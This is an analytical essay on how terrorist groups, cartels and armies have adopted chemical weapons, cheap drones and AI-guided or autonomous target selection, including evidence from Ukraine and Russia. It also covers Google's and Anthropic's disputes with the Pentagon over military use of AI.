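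This was far less than the cult had set out to do, even though it had a lot of money and few scruples. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewed its former leaders to find out why. The cult was partly held back by bad management. GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) explains that the man in charge of the biological work had trained in the wrong branch of biology, and that senior members exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. The police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional attention alarmed the leaders into shelving the programmes several times. Olson adds that most of the recruits were young and inexperienced, and that the cult tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers.

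Aum's leaders therefore showed no restraint, though one of their followers did. Shortly before the sarin attack, a member assigned to prepare devices for releasing botulinum toxin in a Tokyo station chose to leave the toxin out. Any group that relies on people to carry out its attacks runs the risk that one of them will refuse, and weapons that need fewer people reduce that risk.

According to Fox News, Danzig and his colleagues also thought that persistence was the key to the cult's success with sarin, and that even seemingly marginal groups could succeed with time and luck. Difficulty did not stop Aum from trying, or from killing 21 people in the two attacks, but it probably saved a great many others.

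### Why chemical and biological attacks are rare

Few groups have followed Aum's example. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 565 events worldwide between 1990 and 2020 in which non-state actors used, planned to use or threatened to use such weapons. These events killed 980 people, or about 32 a year. Al-Qaeda killed three times as many people with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001. Biological attacks are especially uncommon, at an estimated 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*.

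In *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use*, a report for Congress, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin (2003) examined why most terrorist groups have not used these weapons. She considered technical difficulty the most important reason. Truck bombs are also easier to make and usually kill more people, and groups tend to copy whatever has worked before. Even a recruit willing to die in an explosion may not want to die slowly of a disease. Most groups also do not want to alienate the people they claim to fight for.

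Only the last of these reasons resembles a norm. A group that prefers truck bombs because they kill more people would switch to chemical weapons if they became easier to use. *Strategic and Political Disincentives to Using NBC Weapons* (Gurr and Cole, 2000) argues that secular groups with political goals are the least likely to use these weapons, because the consequences could wreck what they hope to achieve. There is some evidence that even al-Qaeda's leaders thought this way about brutality in general. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's deputy leader, wrote to its commander in Iraq that videos of beheadings were alienating ordinary Muslims.

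Cronin worried that this political restraint was weakening. Religious groups had grown from 3 per cent of known terrorist groups in 1980 to 43 per cent in 1995, and some of them thought outsiders unfit to live. Deaths from chemical and biological attacks stayed low as these groups multiplied, though they should have risen sharply if fear of losing supporters had been the main barrier. This suggests that the difficulty of such attacks and the appeal of ordinary explosives mattered more.

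The record of Islamic State supports the same conclusion. The group had little concern for outside opinion and used chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) counted 353 incidents in that period. The number peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. The study could not establish why. But about half of the incidents in the Middle East and North Africa happened in 2016 and 2017, when Islamic State was losing the cities it had governed. The group probably stopped because it had lost its workshops and territory, not because it had changed its mind about using chemical weapons.

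### Cheap drones

In her 2020 book *Power to the People*, Cronin proposes a general account of which technologies armed groups adopt. She distinguishes technologies that governments keep closed, such as nuclear weapons, from open ones that anyone can buy and alter. She argues that armed groups seldom invent weapons and instead adopt open technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and usually no longer new. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and by 1879 Russian revolutionaries were using it to try to kill the tsar. Insurgents on several continents later used the Kalashnikov rifle.

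Chemical weapons meet few of Cronin's conditions, but small drones meet nearly all. One of the Chinese Mavic drones that both hobbyists and soldiers fly sells for under $5,000, according to allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), and simpler models cost a few hundred dollars.

Islamic State was the first group to use small drones on a large scale. One of its drones exploded near the Iraqi city of Mosul in October 2016, killing two Kurdish fighters who had brought it down. Within months the group was regularly dropping small bombs from drones. General Raymond Thomas, who headed US Special Operations Command, said that in one 24-hour period the group had 70 drones in the air and nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Iraqi forces still retook Mosul in July 2017.

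The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, fit Cronin's account less well. Their larger drones can fly hundreds of kilometres and rely on Iranian designs and parts, so a state had to choose to help them. In January 2022 they attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three people. Between November 2023 and the end of 2024 they used drones and missiles against more than 100 merchant ships, sinking two and killing four sailors. They have a state sponsor and govern territory, which makes them more like a small national army than a terrorist cell, so their weapons are a poor guide to what a cell could obtain.

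Insurgents in West Africa are a better test because they depend much more on commercial drones. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, made its first recorded drone attack in September 2023, dropping two bombs on a rival militia in Mali, but neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the conflict monitor ACLED showing that JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in Mali, and its predecessors account for another 48. JNIM mostly drops bombs, but analysts say that in 2026 it made more use of drones that dive into their targets.

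These figures count attacks, not deaths. Nobody seems to have a reliable death toll, but individual attacks have been deadly. On 28 September 2026, drones struck a convoy of Russian paramilitaries in central Mali at the start of a JNIM ambush that killed at least four of them. In Nigeria, Islamic State West Africa Province has made only 15 drone attacks since 2024, but *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano 2026) reports that armed drones played a key role when the group attacked four Nigerian military positions at once in October 2025.

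Criminal groups in Latin America have also moved from unarmed to armed drones. Mexican cartels began using drones in the early 2010s, mainly for smuggling, according to GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026). The Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels now routinely use armed drones to attack rivals and police and to frighten civilians. Mexico's army counted five attacks with explosives dropped from drones in 2020 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. In Colombia, a drone attack on a police helicopter killed at least 12 officers in August 2025. *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes footage of a bomb falling towards security forces as some 2,500 police and soldiers raided a neighbourhood.

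Many of these groups first flew drones that carried only cameras or drugs, and armed them later. The US Air Force also flew the Predator unarmed at first, but a cartel, unlike the Air Force, does not have to satisfy lawyers or comply with treaties before arming a drone.

### How methods spread from Ukraine

Buying a drone is easy, but flying one into a moving vehicle takes practice. Small drones that a pilot steers through a video headset became common in Ukraine in 2023. A spokesman for the Malian separatists said Ukrainians gave the group a 30-day course outside Mali that year. The group's drone unit first used exploding drones about ten months later, in July 2024, against Russian and Malian troops in a battle near the Algerian border.

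Ukraine had an obvious reason to help, since Russian forces were fighting for Mali's military government and Ukrainian officials had talked of striking Russia wherever it was present. *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (allAfrica, 2026) recounts a CNN report from September 2026 that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA inside Mali. One of them told CNN that he coordinated the rebels' operations remotely and that Ukrainians had helped to take the town of Kidal that year. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took any direct part in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. But the denials are hard to accept in full, because a Ukrainian intelligence spokesman said in 2024 that the rebels had received the information they needed for that July's battle.

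The drones' effect on the war is less clear. Corey-Boulet and colleagues call them a major factor in the rebels' resurgence across the region. The analyst Sergey Eledinov, writing for African Arguments, doubts that fifteen specialists could transform the fighting, and points out that the FLA and JNIM captured Kidal themselves. Both could be right, since JNIM used drones before the FLA did and may never have needed the Ukrainians. The two groups fight as allies, but nobody has established whether the FLA shared its training with JNIM.

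Skills also spread without any government's help. Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its African branches to use drones, according to UN experts. Videos of drone attacks in Ukraine and discussions of tactics circulate widely online, and GNET thinks Mexican cartels have learned from them. Cartel members have also reportedly gone to Ukraine for combat experience, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the online learning.

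Export controls would have done little to stop any of this. Experts think the West African groups buy ordinary commercial drones and have smugglers bring them across the desert, although no one has traced the purchases. The help from Ukraine is more worrying for a forecast about AI. A government at war was apparently willing to train a group allied with al-Qaeda because they shared an enemy. Another government could hand over guidance software for the same reason, whatever its announced export policy.

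### AI in armed groups' weapons

There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a weapon that chose its own target. Reports from the Sahel and Latin America describe people flying drones by remote control. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe drones with remote pilots, although their article opens with one that "locks on to" a Russian vehicle in Mali, wording that sounds like AI guidance. An ordinary autopilot can fly a drone to a point programmed before launch without recognising anything, so such a flight is not evidence of AI.

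The closest case to an exception is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces fighting for the recognised government had pursued retreating enemy troops in 2020 with weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a data link. The panel did not say whether the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. The forces included militias, but they were fighting on a government's side and a state had supplied their weapons.

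AI guidance is harder to rule out than AI target selection. Some consumer drones have software that keeps a moving car or person in the camera's view, and a group that used something similar in an attack might never mention it. Investigators in Ukraine examine wreckage for such software, but few people in northern Mali do.

Much of what experts have published about terrorists and AI consists of warnings. Ruberry (September 2026) reported in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* that analysts thought the global jihadist movement was too fractured to repeat the attacks of 2001, but that advanced technologies posed equally dangerous threats. Tin and colleagues thought it plausible that terrorists would use drones to spread chemical or biological agents, and wrote that Islamic State had shown interest in 2017. But ordinary explosives have caused the overwhelming majority of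 deaths recorded so far from drones. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to help extremists mainly with propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, and does not expect it to transform terrorism overnight.

Warnings that armed groups would carry out mass chemical and biological attacks have mostly been wrong so far, while warnings that they would use drones have come true. Cronin's conditions would have distinguished these cases fairly well, so it makes sense to apply them to AI. Guidance software costs almost nothing to copy and weighs nothing, and drones with it built in take less skill to use. Armed groups will probably adopt it once it is an ordinary feature of drones they can buy. The Malian separatists were using exploding drones about a year after such drones became common in Ukraine, although the separatists had expert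 help.

Armed groups' lack of AI so far probably has little to do with principle. Piloted drones work well against poorly prepared armies, and a group with plenty of recruits can train more pilots. If African and Latin American governments buy jammers to stop the drones, their opponents will have a reason to want AI guidance.

These groups may take longer to adopt AI that selects targets. An insurgent force that hopes to govern a district has some reason to worry that a drone will mistake a market trader's truck for an army truck. A group that wants to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't have that worry, but it probably has little need for target selection because it can already use bombs.

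### Groups that accept limits

Some armed groups have given up a useful weapon by choice. Armed groups can't join the mine treaty, so Geneva Call, a Swiss charity founded in 2000, offers them a separate pledge. A group that signs it promises not to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, to cooperate in clearing them, and to let outsiders check that it complies. More than 50 groups have signed. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed in 2001, while it was still fighting the government in Khartoum. The government ratified the mine treaty two years later, and campaigners think the rebels' pledge helped persuade it. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed some 20,000 mines by 2019.

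These groups had practical reasons for signing. Mines kill a group's own fighters and the farmers who feed them. A pledge can also bring foreign help with clearing mines. Many signatories wanted to govern a country one day and hoped to look fit for it. Geneva Call's pledge explicitly leaves a group's legal status unchanged, but a rebel commander can take home a photograph of the signing ceremony, which Geneva Call holds in the room where governments signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

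This makes the signatories an unrepresentative sample. Groups sign because they want recognition, and neither Islamic State nor Aum Shinrikyo would have been interested. The reasons for holding back can also disappear. In 1998, when the Taliban ruled most of Afghanistan, their leader Mullah Omar condemned anti-personnel mines as un-Islamic. After the American invasion drove the Taliban from power, they fought for years with homemade mines that exploded when stepped on.

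Geneva Call's pledge forbids mines that the victim sets off, but it lets a fighter keep explosives that he detonates himself when he sees the target. A similar pledge against weapons that select their own targets could let a group keep its piloted drones. Groups that seek recognition might well accept such a pledge as long as piloted drones serve them nearly as well as autonomous ones. They would have much less reason to keep it once jamming had made piloted drones useless.

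## AI-guided weapons in Ukraine and in other militaries

Jamming has made piloted drones much less useful in Ukraine, so both armies have added AI guidance. Both also appear to have tried drones that choose their own targets, but there is no good evidence that either uses them in large numbers.

### How jamming led to AI guidance

Drones cause about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026. His figure may be too high, since he is the country's leading advocate of robot warfare, but the budget also shows the army's reliance on drones. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reports that Fedorov raised spending on drones and similar technology from 60 to 90 per cent of weapons purchases. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports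 that about €30 billion was allocated for 9 million drones in 2026, or roughly €3,300 each.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. In February 2026 many frontline units had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and in some sectors at most a dozen soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Drone pilots are hard to replace, and each side tries to kill the other's pilots.

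An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. The link is usually weakest just before impact, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers and flying low. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, was excited when he arrived but left disillusioned, partly because the drones were so easy to jam. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thinks Jajcay was right at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem. Some pilots avoid jamming by steering through a fibre-optic cable, but the drone has to trail the cable behind it.

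The TFL-1, a small computer that a Ukrainian company put on sale in July 2025, is a typical guidance system. The pilot selects a target, and the computer steers the drone through the last 500 metres, even if the radio link fails. *The Fourth Law*, a profile of the company, notes that the software can follow moving and camouflaged targets. Because jammers also block satellite navigation, long-range drones find their way by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains.

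A supplier's restrictions, like enemy jamming, can disrupt the link between a drone and its operator. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews that intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed. Drones that need no link avoid both risks.

Estimates of how much AI improves drones' hit rates vary. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, piloted drones hit their targets 30–50 per cent of the time in 2024, and developers hoped that AI would raise this to 80 per cent. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimates a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Hit rates depend heavily on the pilot's skill and the amount of jamming.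 CSIS also cautions that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces often expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

Even a smaller improvement would pay for itself. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. A $300 computer raises the drone's price to $800, but if it then hits 75 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $1,070. (The prices are illustrative, but realistic for a simple drone.) The army also needs a fifth as many flights for the same number of hits, which matters at least as much as the savings when pilots are scarce.

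### How many weapons use AI

Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, 0.5 per cent of its drone purchases. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, expected the military to want AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. It isn't clear whether Ukraine bought that many. Axe writes that short-range drones began to receive AI guidance on a large scale in 2025. Larger drones followed in 2026, and since the spring they have been attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

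By 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision, and more than 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. The ministry wants every frontline drone to have such software. The ministry does not give the share of strikes that use AI now, and companies and ministries have reasons to make adoption sound fast. But use has gone beyond trials, since dozens of Ukrainian units use a single model of drone fitted with the TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

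Ukraine also uses AI to advise on targets. Software trained on 5 million battlefield images searches the live video in DELTA, the army's command system, and marks enemy equipment. The ministry says the software finds 70 per cent of the equipment on screen and takes 2.2 seconds to detect each item. The ministry does not report how often it marks something harmless.

Russia has done much the same. In May 2025 its developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that homes in on targets its operators choose, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Ukrainian intelligence also found an Nvidia computer in a Geran-2, a long-range drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* lists target recognition and guidance in the final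 approach among the computer's probable functions. In April 2026 a senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters (carried by ThePrint) that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the planning.

### From guidance to target selection

Guidance software has to recognise an object in a video image and track it as the drone moves. Many systems also draw a box around every vehicle they recognise, and the pilot picks one. For the software to select the target instead, a programmer only has to add a rule for picking a box, such as choosing the nearest tank or the first item on a list of priorities. The camera, computer and explosive can stay the same.

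Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the TFL-1, told WhoWhatWhy in 2025 that his company was already testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them autonomously. Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that had no radio connection and chose its own targets, but had not mass-produced it.

The Hornet, a drone used against Russian convoys, may already belong in this class. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that its AI guidance lets it "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Axe describes the same type of drone as having AI that steers it to a hit after the operator loses contact, which sounds more like guidance than target selection. Both descriptions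 could be accurate if crews use the drone in different ways.

In the 2024 test near Bakhmut, ten drones reportedly attacked without any link to a pilot. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone engineer who disclosed the test, said that people flew other drones over the area afterwards and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that his word is the only evidence for the soldiers' deaths. If he is right, Ukraine had this ability two years before the Crimean tests became public but chose not to use it on a large scale, perhaps because the ten drones achieved so little.

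### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators who studied the wreckage believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that it then chose its exact target there by itself, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

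Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives fairly strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone that killed the three people. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computers' contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

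Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Officials showed reporters two other drones of the type, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Nobody has published pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and all descriptions of the code come from the Ukrainian side. Tu.no reports that investigators read the data from drones that had not exploded. If so, they are assuming that the one that exploded carried the same software.

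Bondar calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the module alone is weak evidence of target selection, because it can run navigation or guidance software. It has also turned up in a Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The missing antennas are better evidence that there was no pilot, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. So the conclusion that this drone selected a propane tank as its target depends on the code.

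Even if the investigators are right on every point, the software only chose a target within a petrol station that a person had picked. The drone did not hit that target because it failed to get round a nearby building. The three people died because the drone crashed, not because the software mistook them for a target, and a drone that worked properly might have blown up a propane tank and killed more. A pilot watching the video could have turned away on seeing people, but it is doubtful that one would have, since Russian operators had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city.

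Ukraine says the tests began in May, and they have continued. On 2 December Russia hit Kyiv with drones that have autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska reports that such systems run on cheap parts, including a computer costing about $100, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks this was partly to calibrate their optical guidance, which would explain why Russia flew them by day, when they are easier to shoot down.

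These attacks also show that export controls can do little to stop this kind of weapon. The Nvidia computer in the cruise missile dated from March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia. Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia but cannot trace each one after resellers buy it.

### Ukraine's rule on human approval

The defence ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. Its rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. Yet Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media. The minister who led the ministry for half of 2026 has also described strikes that its rules appear to forbid. The rules may allow exceptions for tests, but strikes in Crimea are also attacks on real targets.

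Tsvok, who leads Ukraine's work on military AI, says the country operates on the principle of keeping a human in the loop, but neither he nor President Zelensky seems to expect that to last. Tsvok told Reuters in June 2026 that AI could eventually become faster than people, whose involvement would then slow decisions down. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

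Human approval may also mean less than it appears to. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument" because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. That goes too far, since a pilot can still call off an attack if he can see that the software has mistaken a bus for a truck. But he may not be able to see the target clearly. *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian soldier as saying that AI spots a target from a kilometre away when he may not see it at all. A pilot who approves the target at that distance is mostly trusting the software, but if he waits for a clearer view, jamming may cut the link before he can decide. Jamming therefore weakens human control even where the army follows its own rule.

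### The United States, Israel and China

The United States has gone furthest in using AI to recommend targets. With Maven's help, its forces hit at least 340 targets a day in Iran, or about one every four minutes. Maven leaves the final decision to people, and so do American plans for weapons with more autonomy. Small Wars Journal gives the example of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to build legal and operational limits into uncrewed aircraft from the start.

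The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement but doesn't fully define it, and this ambiguity matters most where jamming is heavy. Small Wars Journal recommends that the Pentagon state clearly when people can be taken out of the loop, and warns that commanders in a hard war might otherwise treat autonomy as a necessity before Washington has approved it. Human approval was probably easy to keep in the Iran campaign, because many of the targets were buildings and missile sites that officers could examine in advance. It would be much harder to keep in a war in which an enemy jammed thousands of small American drones. The rule itself could also change, because the president ordered an update to the directive in June.

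In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although checks had shown that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, the full list would have contained about 3,700 mistakes. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, Israel kept human approval as a formal step, but it did very little to prevent mistaken strikes.

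Much less is known about China. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. That year Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including for lethal strikes, but an advertisement is poor evidence of what a drone can do. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no wreckage to examine, and outsiders can't tell whether its forces are choosing not to use such weapons or have had no occasion to use them.

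### What is holding target selection back

Unreliability is probably the most important restraint at present. Suppose 5 of the 100 vehicles on a road are military. The software recognises 70 per cent of the military vehicles, the rate that Ukraine reports for its video search, and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the civilian ones, an invented figure. It would mark 3.5 military vehicles and 4.75 civilian ones on average, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. The same software would make no such mistakes in an area where every vehicle is military. Few civilians remain in the zone along the front between Ukraine and Russia, which is now more than 18 miles wide and in which drones can kill anyone who moves. An army could let drones choose targets there with software that would be disastrous on a road behind the zone.

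This restraint comes from a technical weakness, so it will lessen as software improves. It has little effect on a government that does not mind killing civilians, as the choice of a petrol station for a test suggests.

There is little sign in Ukraine of limits on target types, which could reflect principle if they existed. The ministry says its networks detect personnel as well as equipment, and infantry are among the targets in its training images. Russia's known tests have aimed at objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. A rule against selecting people as targets would have permitted the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

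Senior generals have called Fedorov's ideas fanciful or naive, and Kramer (2026), in *Enter the killer robots*, reports that other commanders find them disconnected from life in the trenches. They object mainly to replacing infantry with machines, and would probably object less if the machines worked. But half a dozen ordinary soldiers whom Kramer interviewed all supported Fedorov's efforts to reduce the number of people at the front, and in one poll 72 per cent of Ukrainians opposed his dismissal. Respondents were not asked about autonomous weapons, but a politician who promises to send robots in place of soldiers is evidently popular in Ukraine.

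The human approval rule is the clearest case of restraint on principle, since armies keep it even though it slows them down. But it has put them at little disadvantage so far. AI guidance already overcomes most jamming once a pilot has picked a target, so letting AI pick the target adds less than guidance did. AI target selection becomes more valuable when jamming cuts the link before the pilot can find a target, when there are too few pilots, or when enemy drones arrive faster than people can respond.

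All three are most likely to coincide in interception, where the moral objection is also weakest because a drone that attacks another drone kills nobody on board. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptors, and Tsvok told the Associated Press in April 2026 that he expected autonomous interceptors to be deployed more widely in the near term. An army that had learned to trust AI to select targets in the air would already have the software, the trained crews and the habit of relying on them when it considered using the same method against vehicles and people on the ground.

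## AI companies that refused weapons work

Armies get much of their AI from private companies, and a company can decline to sell. An AI company owns its models and sets the terms on which customers use them, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists had no authority over the bomb once they had built it. In 2018 Google tried to keep its technology out of weapons, but it gave up in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow two military uses, and by October the Pentagon had replaced it.

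### Google's pledge

Project Maven began as an effort to label objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software. The contract was worth about $9 million at first, but leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

Most Google employees found out about the contract in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. In June it announced that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published principles that included a pledge not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Google would still work for armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and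 rescue.

The Pentagon could find another contractor more easily than Google could replace its engineers. Palantir took over the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon raised that limit to about $1.3 billion in 2025. Nobody seems to have shown that Google's departure delayed Maven by much.

Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons on 4 February 2025. Its new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law, but do not mention weapons. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security. This argument from rivalry is familiar, and Google also had a commercial reason to accept it, since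 its competitors were already moving into defence.

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it removed those words from its policy. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said the change would allow work such as cybersecurity. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril on defences against drones.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Google signed five months after dropping its pledge not to work on weapons. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

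### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's objection to military work was narrow. Claude was the first of the most advanced models to run on classified American networks (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The company loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Under those terms, it supplied advice on targets through Maven but refused to let Claude select them. By contrast, Google's employees objected in 2018 to software that only labelled video.

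Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was provisional. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that AI was not yet reliable enough for them. A company that refuses for this reason could change its mind when its models improve.

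The dispute reportedly grew out of the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. After Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude, officials began to worry that the company would try to limit them. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the same terms. Amodei refused on the 26th.

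The Pentagon argued that a supplier could not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Amodei replied that his two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say in operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon had a point, because a commander does not want to find out during an operation that a supplier reads the contract differently, and voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a government. Anthropic had a point too, because companies routinely sell things on conditions, and a customer that dislikes them can buy elsewhere.

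Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, also said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. He was wrong about autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials can approve them. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. Anthropic's contract term would have mattered most if the Pentagon had loosened its policy, and in June the president ordered an update.

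On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

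### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue twice. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic went to a district court in San Francisco to challenge the orders by Trump and Hegseth and the designation under section 3252, an older defence procurement law.

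| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
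| May the Pentagon stop using Claude? | Yes | Yes |

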